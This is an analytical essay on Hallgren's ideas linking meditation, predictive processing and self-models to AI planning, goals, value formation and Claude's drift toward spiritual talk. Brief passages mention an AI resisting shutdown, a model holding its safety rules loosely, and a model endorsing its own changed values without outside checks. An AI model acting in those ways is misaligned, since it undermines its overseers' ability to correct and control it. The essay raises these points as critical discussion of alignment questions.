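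Gödel's theorems cover formal systems, which derive results from axioms by mechanical rules. They apply to any consistent system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a system can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical sentence (the first theorem, in its modern form), and it can't prove its own consistency (the second). The first half of Hallgren's sentence resembles the second theorem without its conditions. Those conditions matter because the logician Dan Willard built weaker systems of arithmetic that do prove their own consistency.

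The second half doesn't follow. It assumes that whatever can't be proved from within isn't true. Gödel gave the best-known reason to reject that assumption when he constructed, for a consistent system, a true sentence that the system can't prove. Gerhard Gentzen also proved in 1936 that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle from outside it. A sceptic can ask what justifies that principle, and then what justifies the justification, which is the "infinite regress" that Hallgren describes. But a claim may still be true without a final proof. Self-models also aren't formal systems. A self-model is accurate if it predicts well, and like a street map, it doesn't have to contain a proof of its own accuracy.

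Hallgren has a reply, because his post puts these lines under the heading "An example of a pointing out instruction". A teacher gives such an instruction to make a student notice something, so its value depends on its effect, and it could work even if it were false. For example, a student who keeps searching for the ground under her beliefs without finding it might notice for the first time how much she had assumed there was one.

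The reply treats the sentence as an exercise, but read that way, the sentence doesn't support the claim that all models are empty. It is also unclear whether a student who does the exercise has seen something or absorbed a suggestion, and the same doubt applies to reports of small urges in open monitoring. Hallgren ends by saying that his model is consistent with his own experience of meditating. That is fair, but he learned the practice and the interpretation together.

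### The scientific models and their evidence

Musing Mind's *Meditation & Predictive Processing* discusses a more detailed model built from the same ideas by the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen. It relies on precision, the weight that a mind gives to a signal or prediction. Focused attention raises the precision of one object, such as the breath. Meditation then prunes the "counterfactual tree", the branching set of things the mind imagines that aren't happening now. For example, a woman on a train might imagine missing her connection, apologising to her boss and losing her job. She is the main character in every branch, so pruning the branches leaves less of a self to sustain.

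In the illustration above, the meditator gathers evidence against her old self-model until she rejects it. In Laukkonen's model, she stops making many of the predictions that sustained her sense of self. Both could be true, but they have different implications for what happens after a retreat. If her sense of self weakened because she had stopped planning, it should return when she starts planning again, whereas if she rejected the old self-model on the evidence, the change should last even after she resumes a busy life. Hallgren's phrase "loosening your generative priors" could describe either process.

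Another forum post, *Vipassana Meditation and Active Inference*, applies the theory to suffering. It argues that craving and aversion make a person predict a world unlike the actual one, which causes repeated prediction errors. After a death in the family, for example, every familiar place produces an expectation that fails. The post suggests that meditators still suffer but recover faster because they stop generating such predictions, though it says it offers little experimental evidence.

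The brain evidence is suggestive. MindBlog (2026) describes a 2016 meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues that linked focused attention to more activity in regions that control attention and less in the default mode network, which is involved in thinking about oneself. It also discusses a 2024 study by Trautwein and colleagues, who asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Beta oscillations, a fast brain rhythm, decreased in the posterior medial cortex, mainly in meditators who described the most radical changes, including the suspension of agency.

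That last detail favours Byrnes's account over the control criterion, since the sense of a bounded self and the sense of being a doer faded together. The study can't show how the change comes about, because less activity in a region is compatible with a rejected self-model, pruned predictions or an inactive homunculus. Researchers could only choose between these explanations if each model predicted a different result before the experiment.

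These findings don't show that losing the boundary is an improvement. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *Buddhist meditation and changes in the Sense of Self*, note that researchers have typically assumed that less self-related processing means better mental health. Changes in the sense of self, especially at its more basic levels, also occur in psychosis and in depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. In Hallgren's model, a frightening loss of self and a welcome one would both be shifts in the boundary.

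Feeling certain doesn't help to tell them apart. Martin found that PNSE often brought a tremendous sense of having reached a deeper truth, and some participants insisted that people who described it differently couldn't really have it. This is what we would expect from Hallgren's argument about the two readers. If a self-model leads people to notice the evidence that confirms it, the new one will too. A meditator who sees her expanded self everywhere is then in much the same position as the woman who saw an afternoon with a book as proof of her depression.

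## From the meditator's self to agents and AI systems

Someone who expects her actions to fail may also have a self-model that leads her to gather evidence for it. Hallgren describes this case in a short note on becoming more "agentic", by which he means readier to act. The note is about people, but he uses similar reasoning when he asks what an AI system needs before it can plan.

### Predicting and acting

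Hallgren imagines that a mind has a fixed amount of energy, which it can use to predict the world or to change it. These are the two ways of reducing prediction error in active inference. He thinks agentic people use more of their energy to act, so they send the email while others are still thinking about it. He counts himself among the others, and suspects that clever people plan too much because they are good at planning.

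This seems to be a mistake. Suppose someone has 10 hours for a project, and her results depend on her hours of planning multiplied by her hours of acting. Eight hours of planning and two of acting give 16, while five of each give 25. If she is twice as good at planning as other people, the figures become 32 and 50, so an even split is still better. On these assumptions, being good at prediction is no reason to spend more time on it.

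Too much prediction also causes doubt, because a good planner can always think of another way an email could go wrong. This doubt can become self-fulfilling. In Hallgren's example, someone predicts that AI will make him obsolete and that he can't do anything about it because he plays too many video games. He expects acting to achieve nothing, so he doesn't try and goes on playing. Hallgren compares this to learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after failures they couldn't prevent.

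His remedy is to accept in advance that some actions will go badly, make many small bets and review the results. For example, a job seeker might believe that 5% of her unsolicited emails will get a reply, when the true figure is 20%. If she sends none, she will never find out. If she sends ten, she has an 89% chance of at least one reply, compared with 40% if her estimate were right.

Hallgren adds that she still needs a "classifier" to separate generally useful actions from harmful ones. He thinks people who set it too low become arrogant CEOs who never look at the consequences. He would be more careful in parts of AI safety research, where precision matters more. The classifier brings back some of the planning, since spotting a harmful action takes prediction. His advice is therefore best for easy, reversible actions such as sending emails. He supports it with his own experience and cites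 no studies.

### Memory and the line between self and environment

In comments written by April 2025, Hallgren argues that an AI system needs a clear boundary between itself and its environment in order to plan. It has to compare possible actions by their likely results, so it must distinguish the changes it causes from other changes in the world. He thinks memory may make this possible. He suspects that a system without memory has almost no object permanence and no consistent identity over time. It then can't apply a consistent Q-function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring.

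For example, an AI agent might look after a server that keeps crashing. It restarts the server after 20 crashes, and the server recovers 16 times. After 20 other crashes it does nothing, and the server recovers 12 times. If the agent remembers what it did each time, it can work out that restarting raises the chance of recovery from 60% to 80%. From the server's behaviour alone, it could work out only that the server recovered after 28 of the 40 crashes, not whether restarting helped.

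The LessWrong user Noosphere89 replied that memory is useful mainly because it lets a system keep learning for a long time. Hallgren agreed that memory helps with learning but thought that what it teaches a system about its own boundary would matter more. These views are compatible, because the server agent learns its boundary the same way it learns anything else, but Hallgren and Noosphere89 disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the boundary. Researchers could test this by giving one group of agents a full memory and another a memory without any record of their own actions. If the second group planned almost as well, Noosphere89 would be right that memory helps mainly by letting a system keep learning.

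In an older comment, Hallgren wrote that most safety challenges require a system to have a model of itself as distinct from its environment. This is plausible for an AI that resists being switched off, since it has to represent itself as something that people can switch off. It is less plausible for misuse, because a model can help a criminal write malware without representing itself as separate from its environment.

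### A forecast about agents

Hallgren once expected the lack of such a boundary to hold language models back. In a comment that seems to date from between October 2023 and November 2024, he wrote that he didn't expect "agentic behaviour from AI in at least a couple of years". He based this on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which a quantity called phi measures how far a system's parts work as a single whole. He wrote that GPT models have low phi, asked how they would find their own boundaries, and wondered whether external memory would be enough.

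The forecast was somewhat too slow. Programmers were already using AI agents for everyday work during 2025, and by late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

His reason held up less well than his timing. In integrated information theory, phi depends on the physical causes and effects inside the hardware, and the theory's main proponents say that ordinary digital computers have very little of it whatever software they run. Agents in late 2026 run on ordinary digital chips, so by the theory's standard they became agentic without high phi. His suggestion about external memory held up better, since agents now commonly keep notes and records of what they have done. But Noosphere89's view would also predict this.

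### Where goals come from

Alignment researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score for the agent to maximise. Hallgren objects that this assumes what they are trying to study. He would rather ask how goals arise in simpler biological and physical systems, and describe them in terms of information flows and stable boundaries. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar without storing a score for every outcome. Its receptors pass information to the parts that make it swim, and the food it reaches helps it maintain the membrane that holds the receptors in place.

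Defenders can answer that they derive utility functions from conditions on an agent's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. One condition rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

In *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, Hallgren points out that people don't meet the conditions. He draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that a rule of thumb is rational or irrational only relative to the environment where someone uses it. A child might learn to speak up at home and keep quiet at school, and be right in both places. This is a good reason not to describe people with a single utility function, but a weaker one for advanced AI, which might become more consistent as it becomes more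 capable.

Another objection applies no matter how researchers describe goals. Hallgren asked why a utility function couldn't be an ordered list of conditions that an agent only has to satisfy well enough. For example, a delivery robot might first make sure that nobody gets hurt, and only then try to be on time. One reader replied that finding a safe utility function doesn't seem that difficult, and that the "real nasty challenge" is building a superintelligence that has it. A theory of how goals arise would help with that only if engineers could also use it to produce the goals they wanted.

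Hallgren was already thinking this way in 2023, as two of his post titles from that year show. In one he equates power-seeking with minimising free energy. The surprise term in the formula for free energy, −log p(o), suggests why someone might do so, since gaining power can make the world more predictable. Suppose a baker's flour arrives on half of all days. With logarithms to base 2, her average surprise is 1 bit a day. If she gains power over her supply by buying the mill, and flour then arrives on 90% of days, her average surprise falls to about 0.47 bits a day once she has adjusted her expectations.

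But a prisoner's day is predictable too, and he has very little power. Active inference can handle this by treating strong desires as predictions, so a prisoner who deeply expects to walk in the park is surprised every day that he can't. The link to power then depends on what the agent expects. A monk who expects a bowl of rice and a quiet room can keep his free energy low without acquiring anything.

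The other title describes respect for boundaries as a non-arbitrary norm for coordination. Driving on the left is arbitrary because driving on the right would work as well, but staying out of other people's houses is less so because it follows a boundary that already matters to the people inside. In a later comment, Hallgren tentatively applied this idea to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He suggested asking an AI for its best estimate of this volition within given boundaries, which might preserve human agency.

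Reducing uncertainty is in tension with respecting boundaries. Other agents are often the least predictable part of an agent's world, so an agent that only wanted to reduce uncertainty would have a reason to control them. Respect for boundaries has to limit that drive, unless a free agent that keeps agreements is more predictable than a controlled one. That may be true between agents of similar power, but it is doubtful when one is far stronger.

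### Crystals, selves and changing values

In *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, Hallgren discusses how selves and values form. He starts from shard theory, which holds that training gives a neural network several drives, or shards, that are active in different contexts, and he wants to explain why the early shards have so much influence. An agent's self-model determines which actions it considers, the actions determine what it observes, and the observations update the self-model. He calls this a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself.

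A toy rule shows how early differences can grow. Let x be a pupil's confidence that she can sing, from 0 to 1. Confident pupils practise more, so suppose that each year x changes to 3x² − 2x³. A pupil who starts at 0.6 rises to about 0.65 and then 0.72, while one who starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.35 and then 0.28. A pupil at exactly 0.5 stays there, but any small change starts her moving towards 0 or 1. Only 0 and 1 are stable in the way Hallgren's crystals are, returning to their old state after a small disturbance.

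He applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an existing model to give answers that people prefer. He compares it to reheating a crystal so that the surface melts and sets again while the deep structure stays frozen. If he is right, this training could improve a model's surface behavior but leave its older drives in place. One reader asked how much of the early structure would disappear as a system became more intelligent. Researchers could investigate this by training two copies of a model on the same material in different orders, then giving both the same further training. If the differences between them disappeared, the early structure wouldn't have mattered much.

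Hallgren also expects agents that keep learning for a long time to become brittle and strange, which is one reason he thinks groups of agents will become more important. He says he has noticed "frame lock-in" in more sophisticated models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and predicts that models will get better at reasoning within a frame but worse at changing it. He gives no measurements, and when a user talks to a model for hours, the frame may come from the user.

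Meditation appears in the crystals post only in an interlude. Andrés, a guest at a fictional party, says that meditation and psychedelics heat the brain so that its structure can reorganise, and that too much heat too quickly causes a psychotic break. He also says, "The analogy is either very deep or meaningless, I'm not sure which." His views may not be Hallgren's own.

But Hallgren himself made a related claim when he compared meditation to "pruning the bad data from your dataset and retraining your model". Unlike heating, which makes a whole structure easier to change, pruning requires someone to decide which data are bad. A meditator who used her old priors to decide might throw out the evidence that would correct them. Hallgren wrote that this process is "basically guaranteed" to lead to better ways of seeing the world, then added that this is at least the hope.

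The same problem arises with values. Hallgren has asked why people want stable goals when they could want a stable process for changing them. He argues that someone who agrees on reflection that a process is good should accept the values it gives her. He welcomes the change in his own reasons for meditating, but the process produced the person who now approves of the result. If a company's AI model came to endorse its own new values, the company would want some check from outside the model.

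Readers liked the crystal analogy. One wrote that the main post clarified more than all but a couple of posts they had read about the nature of cognition and neural networks. Another called the analogy excellent but warned against overstating it, noting that gold loses only about 9.3 joules per mole per kelvin of entropy when it solidifies (about 1.6 bits per atom), and that liquid helium-3 can be more ordered than the solid. An atom can also belong to only one crystal at a time, while a person can fit the same fact into several belief systems. Hallgren conceded that he might be seeing a connection that isn't there.

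The technical companion, *Crystals in NNs*, had a harsher reception. A critic wrote that it "quotes some equations, makes no progress" and returns to the metaphor more confused. The critic liked the idea of rules of thumb that grow until they meet at boundaries, but wanted to know in what space they grow and how training makes them grow. Hallgren replied that he shouldn't have released the post in that state.

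He has joked about this in a note on writing, where his imaginary audience rejects a careful point about the philosophy of science with "No, we want crystals!" He also says that few people cared about the details of whether active inference accurately models value change in meditation. He wrote another crystals post, which he calls "a bit out there" and says he doesn't fully understand. It was much less popular than the original, and he concluded that he didn't have enough data to know what readers want.

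### Claude's spiritual language

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) that when two copies of the model talked to each other freely, they soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence in 90–100% of conversations. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and spiritual gratitude, sometimes with Sanskrit and emoji. The model also drifted this way within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave it a specific task or role.

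Hallgren wonders whether meditation texts are part of the cause. He thinks they describe bodily sensations and states of being in more detail than Western philosophy does, so a model describing such states would mostly use their vocabulary. His example is *dukkha*, a Buddhist term often translated as "suffering", which he takes to mean something much more specific that combines unsatisfactoriness and impermanence.

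Meditation texts in the training data could explain the vocabulary, but not the drift. Each copy responds to the other's last message, so a slight tendency can build up. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the replies would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns. To test this, researchers could train a small model without any meditation texts and let two copies talk. If they drifted just as far but ended up sounding like Christian mystics, the meditation texts would account only for the vocabulary of the original conversations.

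Hallgren advises people to avoid the word "consciousness" when they discuss AI, because they mean different things by it and often don't notice. He prefers to ask about self-models, or about expressions that correspond to emotions, and to argue directly about when an AI should have moral standing. This makes the discussion more precise, but it leaves out whether the AI feels anything, which many people think matters. A self-model alone doesn't seem to be enough for moral standing, since a car with automatic parking represents its own width and people don't worry about its welfare.

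Hallgren doesn't always follow his own advice. In another note, he predicts that within three to five years AI systems will quite likely have some basic sentience that people can "almost basically prove", given integrated information theory, global workspace theory or a similar theory. Such a proof would depend on the theory being correct, and the two he names can imply different answers for the same machine. For example, a program on an ordinary computer might have a global workspace but almost no phi, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory.

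### Testing contemplative ideas on AI

Most of Hallgren's claims about AI don't depend on meditation. Someone who had never meditated could use active inference to reach his views on memory and goals, and the crystals come from physics and shard theory. But his conviction that an adult's self-model can still change a great deal, and can change for the better, seems to come from meditation.

Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested a related idea in a 2025 paper on what they call contemplative AI. They wrote prompts that asked language models to reflect on mindfulness, emptiness (holding beliefs and goals loosely), non-duality (not dividing self from other) and boundless care. On AILuminate, a set of hazardous requests that tests how safely a model responds, these prompts improved scores by 0.96 standard deviations over ordinary prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random response to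 a contemplative prompt would score higher than a random response to an ordinary one about 75% of the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, the effect on cooperation was more than 7 standard deviations. Effects this large are almost unheard of in studies of people. This one is so large partly because a model's behaviour varies little when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. If the standard deviation between runs were only 2 percentage points, a 14-point rise in cooperation would be an effect of 7 standard deviations.

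These experiments show that the prompts change what models do, but not that they change how a model views itself. Models are trained on many texts in which people who talk about emptiness and care behave kindly, so a prompted model might be imitating those people. An equally long prompt asking for caution and cooperation in ordinary words would be a useful comparison. Having a model hold its goals loosely could also backfire, since it might come to hold its safety rules loosely too.

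Non-duality seems to conflict with Hallgren's own argument that a planning system needs a clear line between itself and its environment, but the two are compatible if the line marks only what the system causes, not whom it cares about. For example, a mother can tell her own hunger from her baby's and still feed the baby first.
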